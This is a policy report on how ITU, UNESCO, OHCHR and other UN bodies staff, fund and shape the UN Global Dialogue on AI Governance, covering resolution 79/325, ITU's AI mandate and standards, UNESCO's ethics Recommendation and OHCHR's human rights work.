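# How ITU, UNESCO, OHCHR and UN inter-agency coordination feed the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance

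## What the Dialogue is and which UN bodies serve it

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Dialogue) is a yearly United Nations meeting where governments discuss how to govern artificial intelligence with companies, researchers and civil society groups. It covers only civilian AI. The first Dialogue was held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, and the second will be in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. In the Global Digital Compact, a pact on digital cooperation adopted in September 2024, UN member states agreed to set up both the Dialogue and an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Scientific Panel), a group of 40 experts who present a report at each Dialogue.

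The UN General Assembly, where each of the 193 member states has one vote, created both in August 2025. It gave the Dialogue no budget or staff, so existing UN bodies do the work. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technologies, and UNESCO, the agency for education, science and culture, coordinated the first meeting. The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET), which follows up on the Compact, worked with them. The Office of the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights (OHCHR) has expertise in one of the Dialogue's main themes but is not on the team that organises it.

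### What resolution 79/325 provides

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), resolution 79/325, established the Dialogue. Paragraph 4 defines the Dialogue, which has no power to adopt rules, as a platform for discussing international cooperation and sharing best practices. The paragraph lists seven areas for discussion, including safe and trustworthy systems, gaps in countries' capacity, human rights, and open-source software.

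Under paragraph 5, the Dialogue meets once a year for at most two days, alongside an existing UN conference or meeting, alternating between Geneva and New York. In paragraph 6, the Assembly chose ITU's AI for Good Global Summit as the host event for 2026 and a UN forum on science, technology and innovation for 2027. The 2026 choice probably influenced who would organise that year's Dialogue, since ITU was already holding its summit in Geneva that week.

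Under paragraph 7, two Co-Chairs lead each Dialogue, one from a developing country and one from a developed country. The President of the General Assembly appoints them. They choose the main topics and write a summary afterwards. So far all of them have been ambassadors to the UN in New York, who also handle their country's other UN business, so they need staff. Each pair serves for one Dialogue, so any continuity from one year to the next has to come largely from the bodies that supply the staff.

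Paragraphs 9 and 10 deal with those bodies. In paragraph 9, the UN General Assembly "encourages" the agencies and other parts of the UN system to consider the results of the Panel and the Dialogue when they help countries build AI capacity, "within their respective mandates and resources". In paragraph 10, it "requests" the Secretary-General to facilitate "appropriate Secretariat support" for the Panel and the Dialogue, "within existing resources and mandates". He is to draw on the whole UN system, including the Inter-Agency Working Group on AI, which ITU and UNESCO lead and which includes more than 50 UN entities.

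A body that helps the Dialogue therefore gets no new money or powers for doing so. It must cover the staff time from its existing budget or look for donors. In paragraph 11, the Assembly encourages states, companies and foundations to give, on condition that the contributions are public.

### Agencies and the Secretariat

The Assembly encourages some bodies and makes requests of others because they have different legal status. A specialized agency such as ITU or UNESCO is a separate international organisation with its own treaty, members and budget. ITU dates from 1865, eighty years before the UN. Under the UN Charter, the Assembly may examine the agencies' administrative budgets and make recommendations to them, but it cannot give them orders. The Secretariat, which includes OHCHR and ODET, is the UN's own staff under the Secretary-General. The Assembly approves its regular budget and can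 assign it work.

| Body | Who governs it | Who pays | What the General Assembly can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| ITU (specialized agency) | A conference of its member states and, between conferences, an elected Council | Member states, each choosing its own level of contribution; companies and other members, through fees | Recommend and encourage |
| UNESCO (specialized agency) | A General Conference of its member states and an elected Executive Board | Member states, through assessed contributions; donors | Recommend and encourage |
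| OHCHR (Secretariat) | The High Commissioner, under the Secretary-General | The UN regular budget; donors | Set its tasks and approve its regular budget |
| ODET (Secretariat) | An Under-Secretary-General, under the Secretary-General | The UN regular budget; donors | Set its tasks and approve its regular budget |

Mostly the same governments sit in all these assemblies, so the legal separation between them matters less than it appears to. But joining a consensus in New York does not commit a government to spending ITU's or UNESCO's money. Each agency's own governing body decides that, and different ministries often represent the country there.

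The arrangement is slightly odd, because the Assembly asked for Secretariat support but ITU and UNESCO, which are outside the Secretariat, ended up coordinating it. The reference to "system-wide capacities" in paragraph 10 allows this, but the Secretary-General could not have ordered the two organisations to take the role, so both had to be willing.

### What the joint secretariat does

A joint secretariat supports the Dialogue. ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026) lists its four members as ITU, UNESCO, ODET and the Executive Office of the Secretary-General, with ITU and UNESCO coordinating "for the first session".

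Three of the four bodies helped select the scientific panel before the Dialogue could have a scientific report to discuss. Paragraph 3 of the resolution required the Secretary-General to issue an open call with published criteria, then recommend 40 people for the Assembly to appoint. No more than two could share a nationality or an affiliation, and UN employees could not serve. Candidates had to disclose financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest. More than 2,600 people applied. According to Secretary-General António Guterres, quoted in the Associated Press's *UN approves science panel on AI impact*, ITU, ODET and UNESCO independently reviewed the candidates before he chose the 40.

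The Assembly approved the list in early 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the remaining 72 members cast no vote. Ukraine objected to only one person on the list, the Russian AI regulation specialist Andrei Neznamov. The United States objected to the Panel itself. Lauren Lovelace, a counselor at the US mission, called it "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and said that AI governance was not for the UN to dictate. The Associated Press reported that she also complained of "the nontransparent way" in which the UN had chosen the members.

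These are separate complaints, and the one about transparency is stronger. The Panel's mandate is to write reports that are "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so it is hard to see what it could dictate to anyone. The UN responds to the transparency complaint by saying that it held an open call and an independent review. That shows who could apply and who read the applications, but not why these 40 people were chosen over the other 2,560 or so, and the resolution did not oblige the Secretary-General to publish his reasons. The review was independent of governments and companies, but the reviewers all came from within the UN system.

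The secretariat's next task was to help the 2026 Co-Chairs, Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, find out what people wanted from the meeting. According to the Dialogue's website, the UN held eight months of thematic, regional and online consultations and received 1,532 written submissions. ITU reported that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first and that most other groups ranked safety first. In more than 500 submissions, respondents asked for the process to continue after July.

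Out of this came an agenda. The United Nations' *Draft Note on themes and structure of the Global Dialogue* folded the seven areas of paragraph 4 into four thematic clusters:

- the opportunities and wider implications of AI;
- AI divides between countries, which took in both capacity gaps and open-source software;
- safe, secure and trustworthy AI, including how far different countries' rules can work together;
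- human rights, with transparency, accountability and human oversight.

Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting* reported that, at a press briefing in April, Tammsaar expected human rights to run through all the discussions but said that stakeholders had also called for a separate theme on the subject. Human rights became the fourth cluster, although states later disagreed in Geneva over how much to say about rights at all. OHCHR is outside the joint secretariat but contributes to the Dialogue's content as one of the UN entities that gave the clusters substantive support.

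On 23 April 2026, ITU's Secretary-General, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, wrote to the organisation's member states to pass on Guterres's invitation. Her letter, *Global Dialogue on AI Governance at Palexpo, Geneva, Switzerland* (2026), also invited any country that wished to support the hosting to contribute "towards defraying the cost of its organization". In practice, "within existing resources" meant that a coordinating agency was still inviting governments to help pay for the meeting about ten weeks before it opened.

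Travel for participants from developing countries also depended on donors, and the joint secretariat selected the recipients after a global call. The United Nations names four contributors, a short list for a forum whose main claim is that every country can take part. They are the ASEAN Foundation, the Slovak foreign ministry and two German political foundations, Friedrich Ebert and Heinrich Böll.

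### The first Dialogue and its summary

Most UN member states attended by either count, though the figures differ. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an analysis by three legal scholars, gives more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states. The United Nations now gives over 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries, including six heads of state or government and more than 60 ministers. The lower figures also appear in CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, a report on the organisers' own summary, and are probably safer to use.

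The Scientific Panel had released a preliminary report on 1 July, after only three months' work, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). Its Co-Chairs, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, presented it on the first morning. According to the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, Guterres drew three warnings from it in his opening speech. The first was that AI is spreading faster than institutions can adapt, having reached a billion people in two years, while the internet took fifteen. The second was that a few companies and countries hold most of the computing power, data and talent. The third was that AI-generated falsehoods can now be as persuasive as the truth.

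In the thematic session on AI divides, Urvashi Aneja of Digital Futures Lab, a research studio in India, singled out the lack of capacity for oversight. Developing countries need help evaluating systems, setting procurement standards and reporting incidents, according to ITU's *Global Dialogue addresses AI risks and disparities*. Linda Bonyo, who heads a digital law organisation in Nairobi, observed that discussions of AI governance are concentrated in Geneva. Her remark applies to the Dialogue itself, which must be held alongside existing UN events and so will keep meeting where the UN already meets.

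The main new undertakings were made outside any agreement among the participants. Guterres announced a child safety pledge for AI companies and a network of centres for AI capacity-building, and he pressed for a global fund to give developing countries skills, data and computing power. Separately, governments and organisations posted more than 350 commitments and initiatives on a voluntary online hub.

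López and Tammsaar published their 18-page summary on 8 September 2026. UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out the four areas where they saw views converging. The first is that AI holds promise for development if countries weigh its risks and build real capacity. The second is that deep divides in infrastructure, computing power and skills persist, and closing them will take sustained investment. The third is that human rights, and the protection of children in particular, need attention throughout an AI system's life. The fourth is that no government, company or institution can govern AI alone, so the UN offers "a distinctive convening platform".

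These four points contain few instructions for UN bodies. They name no agency or office and set no deadline. The Co-Chairs ask the UN as a whole to keep convening and to help existing initiatives fit together better, and their call for capacity-building describes work that several UN bodies already do. The summary is not binding, as the United Nations describes the points as the Co-Chairs' own observations and "not a negotiated outcome document". An agency can therefore ignore the points or, if it wants to act on them, cite them to its governing body as a sign of what governments care about.

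### The timetable to 2027

On 16 October 2026 the President of the General Assembly appointed Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of the Republic of Korea as Co-Chairs of the second Dialogue. Like their predecessors, they will choose topics and write a summary. They must also take on a harder task under paragraph 8 of the resolution, which is to hold consultations among governments "to agree on common understandings on priority areas for international artificial intelligence governance". The result will feed into the high-level review of the Global Digital Compact, due in September 2027 during the Assembly's eighty-second session.

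The first Dialogue did not have to produce agreement, and the starting point for reaching it is not promising. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes the first Co-Chairs as acknowledging that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance", the last of which includes which institutions should do the work. An earlier analysis from the same New York University centre, *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), attributes the difficulty to universal participation, which gives the process its legitimacy but makes it hard to get past the lowest common denominator.

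The supporting bodies have their own stake in the outcome. The United Nations says the four-member joint secretariat serves every Dialogue, but mentions coordination by ITU and UNESCO only for the first. The resolution names host events only for 2026 and 2027. Under paragraph 12, the Assembly may use the 2027 review to decide whether the Dialogue and the Scientific Panel continue on their present terms.

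## ITU: the AI for Good platform, technical standards and training

The first Dialogue met alongside ITU's AI for Good summit, and ITU's technical standards and training programmes are relevant to several of the Dialogue's themes. How much of this ITU can offer in future depends on what its member states allow.

### What ITU's members allow it to do on AI

ITU's core work is in telecommunications. It coordinates countries' use of radio spectrum and satellite orbits under binding treaty rules. It has no treaty on AI. Its authority on AI comes from its members' resolutions, which direct ITU's own work and place no duties on AI companies.

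ITU's main text on AI is *Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)*, adopted by the Plenipotentiary Conference, its highest decision-making body, which meets every four years. The resolution's title pairs AI with telecommunications and information technology, the fields ITU already dealt with. The resolution grew out of two proposals, one from the United States and Canada and the other from European governments, according to *Maintaining the ITU "Artificial Intelligence" Resolution*, an opinion piece by the consultant Anthony Rutkowski on CircleID.

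ITU's more specialised conferences have since added to it. The standardization assembly adopted Resolution 101 in New Delhi in 2024. In a paper for a UN commission on science and technology, ITU (2025) cites that resolution as recognising its role in setting trusted AI standards. The development conference adopted Resolution 91 in Baku in 2025, which seems to be the AI resolution that Egypt put forward. MEA Tech Watch's *Egypt Leads Adoption of UN Resolution on AI in Telecom Development* reports that Egypt's text instructs ITU's development arm to provide technical assistance and training, mainly to developing countries. Egypt had to answer other governments' concerns before it won consensus.

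ITU reads these mandates broadly. Its *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2026) lists support for national AI strategies, a survey of countries' AI policies and a joint statement on children's rights that ITU, UNICEF and a UN committee drafted. Little of that is telecommunications in the ordinary sense, so the objection that ITU is reaching into AI policy has some basis. ITU answers that member states approved the work through their resolutions. A practical argument for ITU's role is that some governments give AI to the same officials who handle telecoms. For instance, the head of the United Arab Emirates' telecommunications and digital government regulator co-chaired an AI governance meeting that ITU held in 2025.

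The United States tried to narrow the mandate at the next Plenipotentiary Conference, in Doha from 9 to 27 November 2026. According to CircleID, it proposed replacing "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in Resolution 214, deleting references to shared concerns, and prohibiting ITU work in support of AI governance, regulation and ethics. Five other proposals, which Rutkowski calls modest, came from African states, European states, Arab states, Australia, and China, India and Viet Nam jointly.

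Taken literally, the American prohibition would have covered ITU's work for the Dialogue. The prohibition is consistent with the US objection to the Scientific Panel earlier in the year. But the US has not rejected ITU as a whole. It welcomed the re-election of Bogdan-Martin, an American who ran unopposed, and won a seat on the ITU Council. *ITU Shatters Glass Ceiling* (Alexander, 2026) describes ITU as one place where Europe and the Trump administration still cooperate. Fiona Alexander is a former US official who managed the government's withdrawal from oversight of ICANN, the body that coordinates internet domain names, so she knows the American position first-hand. The US seems to want an ITU that is strong on spectrum and connectivity and stays out of AI policy.

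What Doha decided is only partly public. Of ITU's 194 member states, 179 attended and 158 signed the Final Acts, according to CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards*. Gibson (2026), in *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies*, gives the agreed priorities on AI:

- promoting the secure and interoperable use of AI;
- supporting international AI standards and best practices that make communications technology more efficient and resilient;
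- helping developing countries build the skills to benefit from AI.

Arete News' *ITU expands global digital agenda from AI to lunar communications* (2026) describes the outcome as an expansion of ITU's AI work. Its list of that work omits governance, regulation and ethics, the three subjects that the United States wanted to put off limits. The Americans may have got part of what they wanted, or the press summary may just have been too short to include these subjects. ITU has restricted the provisional Final Acts to authorised users, so outsiders cannot yet check whether any of the US wording survived. ITU's standards and training work looks safe until the next conference in 2030, but its place in the Dialogue's joint secretariat is harder to judge.

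In a related campaign about the internet, the Internet Society's *Rebuilding Trust* (2026) opposes extending ITU's mandate into areas already managed by multistakeholder organisations, in which engineers, companies and civil society take part alongside governments. The argument applies only partly to AI, because AI has no equivalent of ICANN for ITU to displace. It is stronger for AI standards, which other organisations were already working on.

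### The AI for Good platform

ITU started AI for Good in 2017 to find practical ways to use AI on problems such as disease, hunger and disasters. It hosts the platform with the Swiss government and more than 50 UN partners. The best-known part is a yearly summit in Geneva, which brings together ministers, company executives, researchers and start-ups.

In 2025, the AI for Good summit and a parallel UN event on the information society drew over 11,000 people from 169 countries. In 2026, the summit and the parallel WSIS Forum drew over 12,000 people from 177 countries, according to eTrade for all's *Geneva Digital Week unites the world to harness AI for humanity* (2026). Both figures combine attendance at two events, so they are better evidence of total turnout in Geneva than of interest in AI for Good.

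The platform also runs all year, with near-daily webinars, a start-up competition, robotics contests for young people, and a networking service with over 55,000 members. A community for people aged 18 to 30 has more than 650 members in over 100 local hubs. In 2025 ITU reviewed its whole AI portfolio and assessed whether to expand, keep or close each activity. It counted more than 100 activities but identified just over 40 staff actively running them.

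AI for Good also gave the UN Dialogue something of a trial run. On 10 July 2025, the month before the General Assembly created the UN Dialogue, ITU held its own one-day AI Governance Dialogue at the summit. Ministers and other stakeholders attended, and the two co-chairs, from the United Arab Emirates and France, wrote a summary. The UN Dialogue has much the same form, though this may be a coincidence, since many UN meetings work this way. The important difference is that people working under ITU's auspices do not control the UN Dialogue's topics or summary.

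In July 2026 the summit's main contribution to the Dialogue was practical. The Dialogue met at the same convention centre, Palexpo, and could draw on people who were already coming to Geneva. A small organisation or a poor country's delegation could attend both events in one trip. However, the WSIS Forum ran from 6 to 9 July (APC, *Pushing for grounded and inclusive action at the WSIS Forum*, 2026), and its first two days coincided with the Dialogue, so anyone who came alone had to choose between them on those days.

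Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*, quotes Giulio Coppi of the digital rights group Access Now, who criticises AI for Good for letting companies define what "good" means. In his view, the Dialogue in July raised the alarm about AI's humanitarian risks, while the AI for Good summit that month "spent the week listening to what the industry say 'good' means". Access Now planned a rival event, "Not AI for Good", for the following week.

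Critics found a concrete example in the AI for Good Global Commission, which launched at the summit. It has more than 40 members, among them heads of state, leaders of UN bodies, and executives at technology companies such as Microsoft, ZTE, Nvidia and Amazon. Bogdan-Martin presented it alongside President Paul Kagame of Rwanda and Salesforce chief executive Marc Benioff. The Commission has no members from civil society or universities, and the signatories of an open letter to Bogdan-Martin objected to their absence. One signatory, Sonia Livingstone of the London School of Economics, argued that groups working with vulnerable people are the first to hear from those whom AI harms.

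The Commission's task is to widen access, build trust and narrow digital divides, but it cannot make rules. It is modelled on the Broadband Commission, which ITU and UNESCO set up in 2010. Stokel-Walker points out that about a quarter of the world's population is still offline after 15 years of the Broadband Commission's advocacy. This is a harsh test of that commission, since governments and network operators build the networks and the offline share was far larger in 2010. Still, it suggests that such a commission can do little more than publicize a cause.

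The criticism that the summit promotes AI more than it scrutinizes it is fair. Its purpose is to find useful applications, so it will show more successes than failures, and companies with products to show have the most reason to attend. ITU also relies on businesses for some of the platform's content. For example, it worked with the consultancy Deloitte on the 2025 *AI for Good Impact Report*, which covers AI's effects on work, health care and the environment, as well as its regulation. The Dialogue has some protection from this promotional emphasis because the Co-Chairs choose its main topics and civil society could contribute through the consultations. But it took place in the same building and the same week as the summit, and ITU helped run both.

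### How ITU makes an AI standard

A technical standard is an agreed specification, for instance of how two systems exchange data or how to test a product. ITU says it has over 470 AI standards and related publications, including work still in development. Many deal with communications, such as managing 5G networks, measuring speech quality, monitoring radio spectrum or compressing images. Others cover the energy use of AI systems, deepfake detection, and security and identity checks for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf.

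One standard close to the Dialogue's concerns is F.748.44, which ITU adopted in March 2025. It covers the benchmarking of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots and many other products. Its backers bill it as the first international standard on the subject. ITU standards generally take the following route:

1. A government, company or other member proposes a topic to one of ITU's study groups, which are standing committees of experts from the membership.
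2. If the group accepts the topic, it names an editor. Members then send in text and negotiate over successive drafts.
3. Once the group considers the draft ready, ITU circulates it for comments. For most technical standards this "last call" lasts four weeks, and the standard passes if no one raises a substantive objection.
4. If the draft has implications for regulation or policy, ITU consults all its member states instead, and opposition from a single state at the final meeting can block approval.

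ITU calls its standards Recommendations, and they are voluntary. A Recommendation becomes compulsory only when a government writes it into law or a buyer writes it into a contract. Members accept a quick approval procedure partly for this reason; if every standard were binding, governments would probably insist on negotiating each one like a treaty. A voluntary standard can still matter commercially. Philippe Metzger, who heads the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), another standards body, told Stokel-Walker that following international standards brings a company credibility, access to markets and easier financing.

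The voluntary route also gives more influence to those who take part. The state-backed China Academy of Information and Communications Technology leads the effort to turn F.748.44 into a working test system, and the summit hosted the launch of an international initiative to develop it. Chinese experts also lead a new ITU group on embodied AI, meaning robots and other machines that act in the physical world. Arnaud Taddei of the American chip company Broadcom, who chairs ITU's study group on security, complained that Western executives no longer know what ITU is, while the Chinese "have planned it".

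The influence of ITU's tests depends on who uses them. Whoever writes a benchmark has a large say in what counts as a safe or capable model. A ministry with no testing staff might adopt the ITU method, but a leading developer that prefers other tests can ignore it. ITU reported over 470 standards in both November 2025 and March 2026 but did not say how many are applied, so the total doesn't show how much influence they have.

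The standards are most relevant to the Dialogue's cluster on safe and trustworthy AI. Two governments with different laws can still accept the same test report. Bilel Jamoussi, deputy director of ITU's standardization bureau, argued at the summit that standards are the most practical starting point for cooperation on AI governance. Tomas Lamanauskas, then ITU's deputy head, thought binding global rules were essentially unachievable in the present political climate. Engineers can agree on how to measure a model's error rate, but how many errors to accept in a hospital or a court is a political choice that standards can't settle.

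ITU has also made existing standards easier to find. In July 2025 it launched a database that now lists over 800 standards and technical publications from ITU, the IEC, the International Organization for Standardization and the engineers' association IEEE. The database is useful to small countries that lack the staff to follow all four organisations, and it creates no obligations.

### Training and the AI Skills Coalition

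ITU responds to governments' demand for capacity-building mainly through the AI Skills Coalition, a partnership that offers AI courses with an emphasis on developing countries. ITU set a target of training 10,000 people in 2025. Its March 2026 report to the Council describes new programmes under the Coalition but gives no total for people trained, so the report does not show whether ITU met the target.

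Individual courses have trained far fewer people. Japan-funded workshops in India, Malaysia, Bhutan and Cambodia trained 253 people from 16 countries in 2025. The course AI Governance in Practice began in Geneva in October 2025 with participants from 33 countries and has since run in Africa, the Americas and the Asia-Pacific region. It covers ethics, cybersecurity and law, and participants draft a five-year plan for governing AI in their own countries. This course comes closer than ITU's other training to the help with oversight that Urvashi Aneja asked for at the Dialogue. It is probably more useful to a regulator than a general introduction to AI, even if it reaches fewer people.

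Some of the other training relies on outside money. ITU is setting up AI clubs in schools in Ghana, Nigeria, South Africa, Kenya and Côte d'Ivoire with Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, and the i.am Angel Foundation of the musician will.i.am, who is the Coalition's goodwill ambassador. The clubs will teach AI and robotics to learners aged 10 to 18, especially girls and children in rural areas. Many of these schools would struggle to pay for such lessons. But a company that sells AI is helping to introduce children to it, and ITU would be better placed to teach them about the drawbacks if it paid for the clubs itself.

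That would take money ITU has not set aside. In March 2026 its secretariat asked the Council for more funding for AI work, naming AI for Good, standards and the Dialogue as areas where resources had to keep pace. Bogdan-Martin has some flexibility in the budget, since Alexander credits her with a surplus from tighter spending and cheaper, AI-assisted translation. The decision lies with the Council's 48 member states, which since Doha again include both the United States and China.

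## UNESCO's ethics standard and OHCHR's human rights work

A government can use ITU's standards to measure how often an AI system makes mistakes. UNESCO and OHCHR deal more with whether it should use the system at all. UNESCO relies on a non-binding ethics text that nearly every government has endorsed. OHCHR relies on human rights treaties, which are binding but were mostly written without AI in mind.

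### The Recommendation on the Ethics of AI

UNESCO's 193 member states adopted the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021. It sets out four values: human rights and dignity, a flourishing environment, diversity and inclusion, and peaceful, just societies. Its ten principles cover proportionality, safety, fairness, sustainability, privacy, human oversight, transparency, accountability, public awareness of AI, and governance that involves many groups and adapts as the technology changes.

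The more practical part is specific advice for governments in eleven policy areas, including impact assessment, data policy, gender, culture, education, work and health. The advice on gender, for instance, is to set aside public money for schemes that help women and girls take part in the digital economy.

The best-known sentence, under proportionality, is "AI systems should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes", as quoted in Computer Weekly's *Unesco member states adopt AI ethics recommendation*. Social scoring means rating people on their behaviour or personal characteristics. South China Morning Post's *UN agency pushes global AI ethics norm* called the sentence a ban, and Gabriela Ramos, the UNESCO official who spoke for the text, said such technologies were invasive and infringed human rights.

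The text's provision on mass surveillance is weaker than a ban. It uses the word "should" and doesn't define mass surveillance, and no international body decides whether a country has breached it. That vagueness probably made it easier for governments with very different surveillance practices, including China's, to join the consensus.

UNESCO's constitution separates recommendations from conventions, which bind the states that ratify them. Once UNESCO adopts a recommendation, each government must submit it to the competent national authorities, normally within a year, and later report to UNESCO on what it has done. Reports on the AI recommendation are due every four years. A government that reports no progress has still met this obligation, and UNESCO has no penalty for failing to report. Companies have no duty to report, although the American Society of International Law (ASIL) notes that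 the recommendation is addressed to "all actors in the AI system life cycle".

### Readiness and impact assessments

In Prague in December 2022, UNESCO launched two tools for applying the Recommendation. The Readiness Assessment Methodology examines a whole country, and the Ethical Impact Assessment examines a single AI system. According to UNESCO, member states asked for the country assessment because their institutions and stages of AI development differ so much.

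Chile was the first country to finish a readiness assessment. UNESCO hired Foresight, a Chilean consulting firm, to work with the government. The method starts with a five-part questionnaire on law, society and culture, the economy, science and education, and technology and infrastructure. Some answers are statistics, such as the share of people online, and others describe laws and institutions. The team then discusses its findings with officials, companies, academics and civil society, and writes a report with recommendations. Chile completed the four-phase process in under a year, according to indicelatam.cl, the site of a Latin American AI index.

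In May 2024 Chile updated its national AI policy and sent its Congress a bill to regulate AI. The assessment contributed to this work, but it's hard to say how much. Chile had already published an AI policy in 2021, before the tool existed, and its bill sorts AI systems by risk level, much as EU law does.

The evidence from other countries is mostly about intentions. The government of Laos announced that its national AI strategy would draw on its assessment, which its technology minister called "our strategic compass", according to AI Spectrum India's *Lao PDR sets course for national AI strategy*. India launched its report in February 2026 with support from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, a private donor, according to CADE's *UNESCO and India release AI readiness assessment* (2026).

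In the latest available count, from indicelatam.cl, about 50 countries were working with the methodology, 14 of them in Latin America, including countries that had only started. That count was made before Uruguay, the Dominican Republic and Cuba had published their reports, so the total is probably higher now.

One weakness is that governments help to assess themselves. UNESCO prepared El Salvador's report with the country's AI agency, and the report describes the country's legal framework favourably, according to Digital Watch's *UNESCO assessment supports ethical AI roadmap in El Salvador*. Taking part makes a government more likely to use the findings, but it also gives officials a chance to soften them.

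The Ethical Impact Assessment is mainly for officials who are buying an AI system. They first consider what the system is for, whom it will affect and whether a simpler method would do. They then go through the Recommendation's principles, writing down possible harms and how they will address them. The assessment is most useful before officials sign a contract, while they can still demand changes or decide not to buy. It is voluntary unless national law requires it.

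### The Global Forum and the US departure

Governments compare experiences with these tools at UNESCO's Global Forum on the Ethics of AI, which first met in Prague in 2022. DevelopmentAid's *The 4th Global Forum on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* describes the Forum's purpose as helping all UNESCO members put the Recommendation into practice. The Forum has no power to judge how well they do so.

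Saudi Arabia co-hosted the fourth Forum, a three-day event that opened in Riyadh on 15 September 2026. Xinhua's Arabic service reported 1,200 participants and more than 30 sessions and workshops. According to Xinhua's *UNESCO's AI ethics forum opens in Riyadh, calls for practical governance* (2026), Åsa Regnér, UNESCO's deputy director-general, told participants that governance was struggling to keep pace with AI and that the Forum would explore how to turn principles into practice.

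Abdullah Alghamdi, head of the Saudi data and AI authority, said his country's 2022 AI ethics principles were in line with the Recommendation. He argued that countries should start from common principles and adapt their policies to national priorities and culture. Some adaptation is sensible, since a small ministry can't copy the EU's rulebook. But a government could use the same argument to excuse surveillance that the Recommendation opposes, and nobody at the Forum is responsible for checking whether that happens.

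The United States is due to leave UNESCO on 31 December 2026. It announced the decision in July 2025, and under UNESCO's constitution a withdrawal takes effect at the end of the following year. The State Department objected to what it called divisive social and cultural causes and to UNESCO's admission of Palestine.

Audrey Azoulay, then UNESCO's director-general, put the US contribution at 8% of the organisation's total budget. The core budget loses a larger share, because the US provides 22% of members' compulsory contributions. Voluntary funding may not replace this money for the kind of work UNESCO does for the Dialogue, since the core budget pays for permanent staff and donors often restrict their gifts to particular projects.

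The United States was also outside UNESCO when its member states adopted the Recommendation in 2021, and it rejoined only in 2023. But many of the leading AI companies are American, and the US government will no longer have to report on how it applies the Recommendation. It can still attend the Dialogue as a member of the UN.

### How OHCHR works on AI

OHCHR could start working on AI without a new treaty because the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights already prohibits arbitrary interference with privacy, whether by a police officer or a computer. States that have ratified the Covenant must obey it, but OHCHR cannot force them to, so it relies on investigating, reporting and giving advice.

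Companies cannot join these treaties, so for them OHCHR works from the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. Under the Principles, states must protect people from abuse by businesses, companies should respect human rights, and victims should have access to a remedy. Companies are expected to carry out human rights due diligence, which means looking for harm their products might cause, acting on what they find and reporting the results. The Principles are not binding, though some countries have made parts of them law.

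OHCHR made its strongest intervention on AI in September 2021, when High Commissioner Michelle Bachelet called for a moratorium on selling and using AI systems that pose a serious risk to human rights until adequate safeguards are in place. She also called for a ban on AI uses that cannot comply with human rights law. Her office's report called for a moratorium on remote biometric recognition, such as live facial recognition, in public spaces until authorities could show that it met privacy standards and had no serious problems with accuracy or discrimination.

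No worldwide moratorium followed. The EU has since banned social scoring and restricted live facial recognition by police, but the European Commission had proposed both measures five months before Bachelet spoke. OHCHR probably did more to give campaigners and regulators an authoritative position to cite than to prompt these rules.

OHCHR works with technology companies mainly through the B-Tech Project, which it started in 2019. The project publishes guidance on the Guiding Principles and brings companies together to discuss how to apply them. On 8 July 2026, the day after the Dialogue closed, B-Tech and the business network BSR launched work on building due diligence into the design of AI products, according to the Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026). Design is a good stage for this because changes are cheaper before release. But OHCHR can't inspect companies that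 don't take part, and those that do may well be the more careful ones.

Much of OHCHR's work on technology comes from requests by the Human Rights Council, a body of 47 elected states. The Council has adopted resolutions on new digital technologies every two years since 2019. In 2023 it asked OHCHR to map what the UN's human rights bodies were already doing and find the gaps. In 2025 it passed resolution 58/23, which urges states to prevent the misuse of digital tools against human rights defenders. The United States has taken no part in the Council since February 2025, when President Trump also stopped funding it, according to UNN's *The United States explained its withdrawal from the UN Human Rights Council* (2026).

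The Council also appoints independent experts, who are supported by OHCHR staff but are unpaid and do not speak for the office. One group of these experts, the Working Group on business and human rights, reported on AI in June 2025. Its chair, Lyra Jakulevičienė, told the Council that many governments and companies were buying and using AI without adequate safeguards. According to GCHRAGD's *Interactive Dialogue with the Working Group on the Issue of Human Rights* (2025), a Geneva human rights centre's record of the session, she called for mandatory due diligence and for shifting the burden of proof to AI providers when people seek redress. Shifting the burden of proof would go well beyond most current national laws.

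The newest part of OHCHR's work is a digital human rights advisory service, which UN members acknowledged in paragraph 24 of the Global Digital Compact. Governments, companies and others can ask it for advice on technology and human rights. Under the Compact, the service must rely on existing resources and voluntary contributions, much like the Dialogue. Volker Türk, the current High Commissioner, promoted the service in Geneva in July but named no government that had used it, so its effect is hard to judge.

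### One purchase under both frameworks

Suppose an interior ministry wants street cameras that compare every passing face with a police watchlist. If the country has done UNESCO's readiness assessment, the ministry may already know that the country's data protection law is weak. Its officials would use the Ethical Impact Assessment to ask whether ordinary police work could achieve the same end, how accurate the system is for different groups, and who can overrule a match. They would also have to decide whether scanning everyone amounts to mass surveillance, and the Recommendation gives nobody the power to overrule them if they decide it doesn't.

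A human rights lawyer would first ask whether a clear law authorises the scanning, then whether the scanning is necessary for a legitimate aim, proportionate and non-discriminatory. Scanning thousands of people to find a few suspects would be hard to defend as proportionate, except perhaps for a short time in response to a serious threat. Under OHCHR's 2021 position, the ministry should hold off until it can show that the system meets the required standards.

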